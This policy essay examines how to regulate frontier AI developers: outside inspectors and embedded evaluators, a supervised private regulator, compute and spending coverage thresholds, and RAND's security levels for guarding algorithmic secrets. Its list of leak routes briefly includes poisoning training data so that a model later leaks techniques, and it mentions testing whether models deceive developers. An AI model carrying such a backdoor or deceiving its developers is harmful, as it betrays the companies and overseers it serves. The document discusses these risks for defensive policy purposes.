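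A strict rule can be meaningless if there are too few examiners to apply it. OpenAI's federal blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could proceed if the tests missed a deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

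The objection that governments lack expertise is weaker for security than for model testing. Working out whether a new model might deceive its developers requires AI specialists, who are scarce. Checking who can open a folder, or whether one engineer can change a monitoring system without a second person's approval, is closer to what government security agencies already do.

### A private regulator under public supervision

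The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026. Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have since backed the idea, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a version that the White House was reviewing in July.

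The body Thomas proposes differs from RAND's consortium because membership would be compulsory and its rules would have the force of law. A government supervisor would have to approve every rule. The supervisor could also set a deadline for the body to produce a rule on a particular subject, such as protecting training methods, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate.

The body's own staff would audit developers' work, from selecting training data to monitoring after release. They would normally try to settle disputes by getting the developer to fix the problem. A developer could appeal a formal decision to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

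Thomas's most useful idea for internal governance is that the body could license the company safety officers who sign off on safety tests and seat them on a committee drawn from all the companies, with direct access to the body's board. A license would make the officers personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another employer. If a chief executive removed one of them, people outside the company would probably notice.

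A regulator built around an industry may end up serving that industry's interests. RAND found some evidence of this risk in electricity, where a federal review concluded that the industry's cybersecurity standards did not fully match best practice. Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three seats on the regulator's board, and new independent members would need support from both the industry and the existing independent members. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the regulator, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its money.

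ARI proposes different protections for its private examiners. The regulator would collect and distribute their fees, limit how much of their income comes from any one developer, and restrict job moves between examiners and the companies they examine. These precautions are sensible, but developers would still know much more than anyone else about what the rules should cover.

The risk of political control is an argument for Thomas's design. He writes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president could therefore replace the leaders of a government inspectorate if they offended a company the president favoured. Under Thomas's plan, only the private body's board could remove its members, although the supervisor would still answer to the president.

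### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and that developers should slow down. He proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.

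In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he compares embedded evaluators to bank supervision and wants them at all frontier companies. Developers would also have to assess their security and monitoring whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed firms would test the models, and regulators could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei thinks self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that ignores good practice could endanger the public.

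Permanent evaluators could catch things that a yearly auditor would miss. Someone who works alongside the staff might hear within days that the risk officer had left, or that an engineer had changed a monitor without review. But checking safety practices is a different job from catching spies. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* addressed security more directly, proposing that developers secure their whole development environment against external and internal threats. That wording is broad enough to include training methods, whereas the state laws refer to weights.

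Early experience suggests that employee-like access is hard to arrange even with willing companies. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, developers have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee could see, partly to protect their intellectual property. This secrecy limits the supervision that is supposed to make the developers safer.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC story reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believed they were really dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, a company can't easily enforce strict controls on leaks and also encourage frank conversations with evaluators unless it says clearly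 what employees may tell them. A law that required embedded evaluators would need to protect those conversations.

Some critics distrust the proposals because of who is making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Anthropic's lobbying gives this criticism some support. Amodei wrote in a November essay that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further. But a draft bill that Anthropic had earlier shared with Congress would have overridden so much state law that thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei's motives are a reason for someone other than the developers to choose the evaluators, pay them and define their access, though they don't settle whether evaluators would work.

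### Leaks from inspectors

Every inspector who learns a developer's secrets is one more person a spy could bribe, threaten or hack. Even a company that spends heavily on its own defences could lose its best method through a regulator's laptop. Mitch and colleagues report that developers may hesitate to admit government red teams partly for this reason.

Inspection lowers the overall chance of theft if it reduces the risk at the company by more than the inspectors add. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of losing an important method in a given year. If inspections cut that chance to 6 percent and the inspectors themselves add 1 percentage point, the total falls to about 7 percent. If inspections cut it by only half a point, the developer would be safer without them. The RAND study does not estimate either effect for AI developers.

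The danger also grows if inspectors keep copies. A thief would normally have to break into five companies to steal the best methods of five developers, but an archive at the regulator would hold them all in one place. Inspectors could avoid creating such an archive by reading documents at the company, as the Illinois law lets developers require of auditors.

How much an inspector needs to see depends on what they are checking. To find out whether too many people can open a folder, an inspector needs the list of people with access and the log of who has opened it, but not the method stored inside. A red team can use a dummy file to test whether a real one would be safe. Judging whether the company has correctly identified its most valuable methods requires knowing more about the methods themselves.

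Some supervisory proposals would expose far more sensitive information than a security inspection would. ARI wants quarterly reports on how far each developer has automated its research, including the share of computing power it devotes to autonomous work. Embedded evaluators would examine training itself. These arrangements may be worthwhile for other reasons, but lawmakers should not assume that the safeguards for a security inspection would be enough.

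Confidentiality reduces the chance of leaks but makes it harder for the public to tell whether supervisors are doing their job. ARI would keep the detailed research reports secret and publish only summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, along with combined figures for the industry. Outsiders might therefore have no way of knowing if examiners became too friendly with a developer.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes notices of violations and penalties on its website, and the Department of Health and Human Services lists breaches of health information that affect more than 500 people. An AI inspectorate could similarly announce that a developer had failed to control access to its training methods without describing those methods. The inspectorate would be wise to wait until the developer had fixed the fault, because an earlier announcement would alert spies to the weakness.

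## Which companies a compute or spending threshold covers

Inspectors can examine a company only if the law covers it. A good threshold would cover every company that could cause serious harm by losing a secret, hiring a saboteur or dropping an internal check, and few others. Legislators and their advisers have tried to identify those companies by the computation they use, the money they spend or earn, or both.

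### The thresholds

- Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.
- California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act reserve most of their duties for large developers. Such a developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois's SB 315 also combines training computation with a $500 million revenue test.
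- ARI would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year.
- Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations. It adds a money test, which a developer meets with either annual AI revenue above $500 million *or* an AI research and development budget above $1 billion.

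New York originally used computation to decide which developers were large. It adopted California's revenue figure when it amended the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The federal FRONTIER Act would sort developers into tiers by revenue and spending. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the large tier starts at $50 million of revenue plus $1 billion of specified expenditures, and the very large tier starts at $5 billion of revenue plus $10 billion of those expenditures.

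Whether a law joins its criteria with "and" or "or" affects which companies it covers as much as the numbers do. A company with no product yet, such as Safe Superintelligence, could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and still not count as large in California or New York, because it would have no revenue. It would also fall outside the FRONTIER Act's large tier. Anthropic's version would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

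### Training compute as a proxy for capability

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a first filter. Regulators would use it to find models that deserve a closer look, update it as the technology changed and supplement it with other measures. A compute threshold also lets companies tell whether a law covers them without waiting for an official to decide. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional start-up called Unicorn AI plans a training run at four times the legal threshold, and its engineers and lawyers can see that the law will apply.

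The proxy began to look weaker in September 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. The model beat other leading models in mathematics and coding, and its answers improved when it used more computation to produce them. A training threshold does not count that computation. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that outperformed many frontier models in those subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that people disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but that it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

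Each earlier GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that letting agents use more computation on a task changes how capable they appear.

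The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. This evidence covers only one company, but that company has some of the strongest models in the world.

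Anthropic has responded by proposing a lower threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it had recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The proposal is harder to dismiss as self-serving because McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

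A lower compute threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research organisation, likewise concludes that regulators must either raise a fixed threshold over time or cope with a large number of models. But one company can train dozens of models, and a revenue or spending test can exclude small companies, so covering too much is a manageable problem for a rule that includes such a test. If developers must meet both tests to be covered, however, the rule still misses an efficient developer that never reaches the compute threshold.

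Computation is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. They also imagine a developer using a covered model to find a more efficient design, then using that design to train a successor below the threshold. New York counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Two states with the same threshold could still get different totals for the same model if they treated artificial training data or repeated runs differently.

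Other model properties aren't obvious replacements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed it as one basis for limits on the pace of development. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports a comparison by Kaplan which suggests that loss would make a poor trigger on its own. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on a capabilities index, while o3 had a worse loss of 0.902 but scored 149, so a limit on loss would have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

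ARI and Anthropic both suggest that regulators might eventually base the threshold on models' capabilities instead of compute or spending. Capabilities are more closely tied to the danger, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a threshold would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

### When one large model is enough

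The state laws may still cover Anthropic despite Kaplan's figures. As a commenter pointed out in reply to backslashN, the figures are consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. The text from the New York State Senate (2026) defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The definition sets no time limit, so a single qualifying model can keep a company covered while it releases smaller ones. A company also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run intended to pass the threshold.

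This doesn't help with a company that has never trained such a model, even one founded by the people who built a covered developer's largest model. A company can also stop meeting the revenue and spending tests. A developer whose revenue falls below $500 million no longer counts as large the following year, and ARI's test requires $100 million of training spending within the past year.

A more serious problem is that many of the duties apply only to models above the threshold. New York's safety framework applies to the developer's "frontier models", and the law defines a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model. Suppose a company trained one model with more than 10^26 operations in 2025 and a much better one with fewer in 2026. The company is still covered, but its framework does not have to cover how it protects the better model's weights or manages the risks of using that model internally.

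The same wording affects which incidents must be reported. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. New York's law could also leave an incident outside regulation, even if the company is covered, because it requires reports only on incidents involving frontier models.

### Evading a spending threshold

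A spending trigger avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how a company trains any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect it to need revision less often, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. However, a company could rearrange its accounts to stay under the threshold. For example, a developer that spends $2.4 billion a year could divide its research among three subsidiaries that each spend $800 million, so none would reach $1 billion.

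Other areas of law already deal with this trick:

- Under a common control test, which banking regulators use, the law would add up the spending of all companies with the same controlling owner. The three subsidiaries would count as one developer spending $2.4 billion.
- Under the integrated enterprise test in labour law, nominally separate companies count as one employer if they operate as one, for example by sharing managers and staff.
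- A court can "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding a company's separate legal identity when its owners have abused it.
- In a bankruptcy, a court can combine the assets and debts of related companies.

A common-control test looks the most useful because a statute can include it from the start, while veil piercing usually requires a lawsuit after something has gone wrong. New York already applies a common-control test to revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause has no such test, so a legislature that adopted the clause should add one. They argue that bad-faith evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies, which is probably right for a crude split like this one.

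Export controls provide a comparison. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department clarified that Chinese companies can't use overseas subsidiaries to get around limits on advanced chips, according to a news brief published with The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. The government was able to respond to this workaround, but it had to state the rule explicitly.

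Honest companies could also count their spending differently. If a developer buys $3 billion of chips and uses them for four years, it could count $3 billion in the first year, which puts it over the $1 billion threshold, or $750 million in each year, which may not. The sample clause also covers only research aimed at models with roughly human-like breadth, so a company could argue that some of its work had a narrower purpose. These disputes matter for a company near the threshold, but not for one that spends $10 billion.

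### Four invented companies

Spending is still a proxy, and a company's budget may reveal little about the value of what it knows or can access. Four hypothetical companies show where the triggers differ:

- Alder is a large laboratory that has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations. It earns $9 billion a year from AI and spends $7 billion on AI research, including $2 billion on training.
- Birch is an efficient laboratory whose models match Alder's, although none has used more than 6 × 10^25 operations. It earns $900 million a year from AI and spends $1.4 billion on research, including $300 million on training.
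- Cedar is a start-up of 40 people that has found a way to train frontier models at a tenth of the usual cost. It has tried the method only on small models, spends $30 million a year and has almost no revenue.
- Dogwood is a contractor that maintains Alder's computing clusters, and its engineers can open Alder's research code. It earns $700 million a year but trains no models and does no AI research.

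| Company | Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion of research | California and New York: 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue | ARI: 10^26 operations and $100 million of training | Anthropic: 10^25 operations, and $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Birch | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
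| Cedar | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Dogwood | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The triggers give different results only for Birch. The two set at 10^26 don't cover it, even though a spy who stole its methods could do as much harm as one who stole Alder's. If Birch cut its research spending to $600 million, Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would no longer cover it either, but Anthropic's test still would because of its revenue.

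No reasonable threshold would cover Cedar. A legislature could lower the spending figure to $30 million, but it would then regulate many ordinary start-ups to find one with a major technique. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high threshold because it spares small companies and saves scarce regulatory staff for the largest ones. One drawback of that choice is that it misses Cedar, at least until a larger developer buys the company or its method.

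Dogwood needs a different solution, because a threshold for frontier developers may not cover it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. But the law can make Alder responsible for the access it gives to outsiders, as the EU Code does by requiring background checks on contractors who can reach unreleased weights. The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview came through a contractor, and a duty on Alder would address that risk under any of the four triggers.

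### Evidence that would favour one trigger

The case for a spending trigger depends largely on how many real companies resemble Birch. Anthropic's figures show that a frontier model can fall below 10^26 operations, but not that any frontier company has kept all its models below that threshold, and Anthropic probably hasn't.

A regulator could find out whether a compute threshold would miss any leading developers by collecting from each, in confidence, the compute used in its largest training run, its research spending, its revenue and its models' results on independent tests. If every developer with top results had trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold would miss none of them. If several had not, spending would be the better trigger. Public estimates can't answer this question, because developers usually keep their training compute secret and,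 according to McCandlish, outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's.

The regulator could also give one company's books to several accountants and ask each to calculate the company's total spending on advanced AI research. Large disagreements would count against a spending trigger only if some of the totals for a real company were above $1 billion and others below.

It would help to know where important algorithmic techniques come from. A threshold that misses Cedar is tolerable if nearly all of them come from companies that spend billions, but no trigger based on size will protect algorithmic secrets well if start-ups and universities produce many of them.

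On current evidence, the safest change to the state laws would be to keep the existing test, a model above 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue, and also cover any developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI research. That would bring in Birch without dropping any developer already covered. But legislatures would also have to rewrite the duties that apply only to frontier models, because otherwise Birch would have to publish a safety framework for models it doesn't have.

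## Whether regulation can protect algorithmic secrets

A legislature that wanted Birch to guard its training methods could add "unpublished techniques" to the list of things a developer must secure. It would then have to decide which techniques count and how well the company must protect them. Both decisions are difficult because legislators don't know what the techniques are, and naming them in a statute would reveal them.

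The July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is the fullest guide to how well a technique can be protected. It describes the security a company would probably need to keep a given technique from a given class of attacker. A legislature can use the study to see what a security duty would involve, but the study takes no position on whether the law should impose one, and it leaves companies to decide which techniques deserve that security.

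### What makes a technique hard to guard

The study defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system, whether they apply during training, after the main training run or when the finished model is in use. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. It is still very broad, and can include both a prompt format that takes two sentences to explain and a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code.

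Four properties affect how hard a technique is to guard:

- **Size.** One person can memorise a short idea, while a large engineering system is harder to carry away.
- **Access.** Every extra employee or contractor who works with a technique is another possible leak.
- **Location.** Each place where a technique exists, from code to people's memories, invites a different kind of attack.
- **Observability.** Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from how a model behaves. The idea of a model that reasons before answering was easy to notice and copy, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

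A thief would also want the technique more if it transfers easily to other models, or if it is likely to stay valuable for a long time before somebody rediscovers or improves on it.

The most valuable techniques can be hard to defend. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. RAND recommends banning model weights from laptops even at its second security level, but researchers couldn't work under a similar ban on techniques because they need to discuss and modify them every day.

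A thief who lacks the resources to use a stolen technique could still sell it to someone who has them. Many techniques applied after training are cheap, so even a small team could use them to strengthen a model that anyone can download. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind a model, so RAND's measures for protecting techniques supplement its measures for protecting weights.

At least one theft of algorithmic secrets has already happened. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) recounts how a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models.

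### How techniques leak

RAND's findings rest mainly on the judgement of 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten of whom contributed separately. They marked which attacks were feasible for each of five classes of attacker and how much various defences would help. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale and compared the two sets of scores to find where the proposed defences were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts and reviewed published cases of espionage.

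The scores are informed opinions and do not measure how often attacks succeed. Most participants specialised in security, and RAND lists only one with expertise in AI research. The study is therefore a better guide to how spies work than to how much a precaution would slow researchers down.

The researchers identified 44 ways to obtain a technique, in nine categories. They took 38 from RAND's earlier study of weights and added six:

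- drawing the technique out of someone in conversation
- learning it from a former employee
- watching or listening from outside a building
- watching or listening from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks techniques.

Five of the six work because a person can read, hear or remember a technique, which nobody can do with a file of weights.

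The experts were most concerned about human intelligence, which means recruiting, bribing or tricking people who know the secrets. An employee may give a method away at a conference without realising it. Even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or tampered open-source software, because those attacks rely on the company's own mistakes. A law could prevent some of these losses by requiring ordinary care.

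The company's own AI tools are a newer source of leaks. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might show an employee a method from a project they have no permission to see. Blocking the employee's access to the project's folder doesn't help if the assistant can still open it.

### The five insight security levels

RAND's five insight security levels (ISLs) are cumulative, and each matches a class of attacker:

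| Level | Attacker | Typical measures | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, encrypted disks, intrusion detection | Minimal |
| ISL2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; secure messaging; exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments; no personal devices or removable drives; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable limits on how people work |
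| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two-person access; shielded rooms; strict travel rules | Major changes to offices, collaboration and employees' private lives |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's resources | Isolated facilities; government-cleared staff; no remote work on the techniques; possibly housing on site | Security takes priority even when systems fail |

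A company at ISL1 to ISL4 can "likely" stop most attackers of the matching class. For ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that a company could plausibly claim to do so.

The main defence from ISL2 upwards is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets so that each person and system holds only the part it needs. In the study's example, an invented company's training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computation. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, is choosing what training data to collect next and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

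If the company takes no precautions, a colleague can paste the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs the exchange, but any employee, or a thief who steals one employee's password, can still open the training team's files.

At ISL2, Dr. Chen has no access to those files, and the head of the training team gives her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, which is all she needs. At ISL3, the company formalises this arrangement by making the two teams separate compartments with meaningless codewords. A member of the training team writes a summary that leaves out the method, and an alert goes off because the two compartments have never exchanged material before.

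At ISL4, two people must approve the summary, which carries a hidden marker so the company can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. The compartments also use separate encryption keys, so breaking into all of Dr. Chen's systems would reveal nothing about the recipe beyond the summary. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator without access to technical details passes on her request, and two people deliver the answer on a drive.

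Once the work is divided into compartments, a spy has to attack each one separately. But Dr. Chen can only ask for what she already knows she needs. If the recipe would work much better with a kind of data that neither team has considered, the teams are less likely to discover it. RAND acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, which makes it hard to confine each person to one compartment.

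The experts agreed on compartmentalization, the danger from insiders and what belongs in the two lowest levels. They disagreed about physical protection. Some with backgrounds in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most of those with backgrounds in intelligence thought them essential for defending against states.

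They also disagreed about measures that reduce productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive, but they disputed whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular company. That depends on what the company's secrets are worth, which RAND did not try to estimate.

### What a nine-month lead is worth

One way to value an algorithmic secret is by how much computation it saves. RAND's figure for 2012 to 2023, a halving of the computation needed every eight months, is equivalent to a gain of about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. It combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, uses families of models built with the same methods to estimate how much the score rises with computation alone, and attributes further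 improvement to better algorithms.

If computation becomes *g* times as effective each year, a lead of *t* months is worth a factor of *g*^(*t*/12). For nine months:

- at threefold a year, 3^0.75 ≈ 2.3
- at sixfold a year, 6^0.75 ≈ 3.8.

A developer nine months ahead could therefore spend $1 billion on computation and match a competitor that spent $2.3 billion or $3.8 billion. A thief who stole all the algorithmic secrets behind that lead would gain the same advantage.

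This calculation assumes that the thief gets all nine months of improvements, can use them, and wouldn't otherwise have learned any of them. It also assumes that the cost of training is proportional to the computation used, and that progress is steady and equally useful for small and large models. Ho and colleagues made this last assumption because they lacked the data to test it.

The rates are very uncertain. Estimates from different model families ranged from no annual gain to a fiftyfold one, so the gain over nine months could be anywhere from nothing to about 19-fold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, they estimated a gain of about ninefold a year, or 5.2-fold over nine months.

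Progress is also uneven. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, says that replacing an older design with the transformer in 2017 and 2018 brought a huge improvement, and that the transformer's advantage grows with the scale of training. Valuing secrets by the average rate of progress will therefore undervalue a rare breakthrough and overvalue most other secrets.

The older rates may also be too low for today's leading developers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. If the pace of efficiency gains had doubled, a sixfold annual gain would become 36-fold, and a nine-month lead would give about a 15-fold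 efficiency advantage. This is only an illustration, because METR measured capabilities, not efficiency, and warned that its index might exaggerate the improvement.

The same formula gives a rough lifespan for a secret. Suppose a developer finds a way to train models at a tenth of the usual cost. If the field's efficiency improves threefold a year, other developers would take about 25 months to achieve the same saving by other means, or about 15 months if it improves sixfold. The isolated facilities and vetted staff required for ISL5 can take years to arrange, so a company can't wait for a discovery before it starts. It must decide whether to have them based on the expected value of all its future secrets.

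### Writing a rule without naming the secret

Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that a legal description of dangerous algorithms could reveal them to adversaries. If a regulation merely named an unpublished training method, foreign laboratories would learn that the method was worth trying, which could save them months of failed experiments. Even a list of approaches that didn't work would help them. The list would also become outdated whenever a developer found something new.

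A vague rule avoids these problems but is hard to enforce. If a law required "reasonable protection for valuable techniques", a company could call a method a minor adjustment until it was stolen, and an inspector who had never seen the method couldn't dispute this. RAND's definition would have the same defect if used in a law, since researchers at a frontier developer try to "materially improve" their models every day. Courts apply similarly broad standards in trade secret cases, but usually after a loss. By then they know which secret is at issue, while a law meant to prevent the loss has to work before that is known.

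The law could require each developer to classify its own secrets by keeping a confidential register of its most valuable techniques. Each entry would need only a codeword, the location of the files, the person responsible and a list of who has access. An inspector could then compare the access list with the actual permissions without learning the technique.

The company would have a reason to leave techniques off the register, since each entry would bring extra work. Omissions would be harder if the law defined what must be registered by its effect. For instance, it could require a company to register any unpublished method that cut training computation by at least a quarter in its own experiments. This would reveal the threshold to the public but not the methods used to reach it. Inspectors could sample experiment records to look for methods missing from the register.

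The test would still miss some methods. A method may look unimpressive in small experiments and become valuable only at a larger scale, as the transformer did. Another may make a model better at designing weapons without saving any computation, so the law would need a separate criterion for dangerous capabilities. A company might also avoid running the experiment if it expected an awkward result.

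A law could require ISL3, or an equivalent level of security, for everything on the register. Inspectors could check many of its measures without seeing any secrets. For example, they could check whether researchers use personal laptops and whether the company logs transfers between compartments. The requirement would also apply whatever form a technique took, as RAND's levels do.

The levels would need more work before a regulator could enforce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that their lists are not a complete standard, that the best arrangement for a company may differ from them, and that they have not ranked the measures within each level. A regulator could partly address this by accepting alternatives that achieve the same result, as the EU Code does.

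A more serious difficulty is that ISL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, while the strongest public argument for regulation is the threat from foreign states. A law could plausibly require ISL3 of every large developer, because it resembles what security-conscious defence contractors already do. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a company works and might be impossible without government help. An ISL3 rule would still be useful because it would deny states the easy methods that work against careless companies, but the government should not expect it to stop a determined intelligence service. If the government wants that protection, it should probably reserve ISL4 for a few exceptional techniques and help to pay for it.

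A company could send a regulator a confidential explanation of each important technique, so that officials could judge whether the company had classified it correctly. But these filings would create the kind of central archive that on-site inspection avoids, so filing only the register would be safer.

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows that a developer can let outsiders examine sensitive research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from August 12 to October 29, interviewed staff, and had data on training, computation and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily, while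 a regulator would also have to deal with companies that resisted. The episode also doesn't show whether METR's own systems could keep out a foreign state.

Export-control and classification laws, unlike a security duty, can stop a company from sharing a technique it wants to share. American export rules can treat telling a foreign national about a controlled technology as an export, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. But the government publishes its list of controlled technologies, so a precise entry could reveal the secret. A broad entry, such as "methods for training frontier models", would not reveal it, but could make ordinary conversations between colleagues illegal without a licence.

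Classification avoids the need for a public list, because officials can keep the descriptions of protected techniques secret. Congress would have to extend classification to private AI research, as it would the rules for cleared contractors. Nuclear weapons design is a precedent, since American law treats it as secret from the moment of its creation. Classifying AI techniques would resemble ISL5, which restricts the most sensitive ones to people cleared by a single country. Companies would lose the help of many foreign researchers on their most important work.

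Officials also can't classify a method they don't know about. They would depend on developers to recognise and report important discoveries, so even the strictest approach would need something like the register. A sensible law would start by requiring a register with a test based on effects, security at about ISL3, and inspections on the company's premises. Officials could enforce it without publishing any technique, but its success would depend heavily on whether inspectors could spot missing entries.

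### The case for openness

All this assumes that keeping techniques secret is desirable. Many important techniques became useful to the whole field because their inventors published them. RAND's appendix describes dozens of valuable methods, including the transformer and ways to predict how models improve with scale, and cites public papers for them. This shows how much each developer has benefited from other people's published work. It doesn't prove that openness works better, since RAND could hardly describe methods that companies had kept secret.

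Publication can also make AI safer. Training on human feedback, for example, helps models follow instructions and behave as people want. Because its inventors published it, other developers could use it and outside researchers could study its faults. The same technique may improve both capability and safety, so a law that discouraged developers from publishing anything valuable would also suppress some safety research.

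Another objection is that competitors will make the discoveries themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models on several benchmarks while using about a tenth as much computation and money, according to public reports that RAND cites. Its own algorithmic innovations were part of the reason. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because its reported training cost of $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. Even so, better security at American companies can't stop a capable competitor from developing its own algorithms.

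Rediscovery reduces the value of secrecy without eliminating it. If a competitor would find a set of improvements within three months, protecting them preserves an advantage equivalent to about 1.3 times the computation if algorithms improve threefold a year, or 1.6 times if they improve sixfold. That may justify ISL2 but probably not a shielded building. A method that nobody else would find for two years justifies far more protection, but a company can't know in advance how long rediscovery will take.

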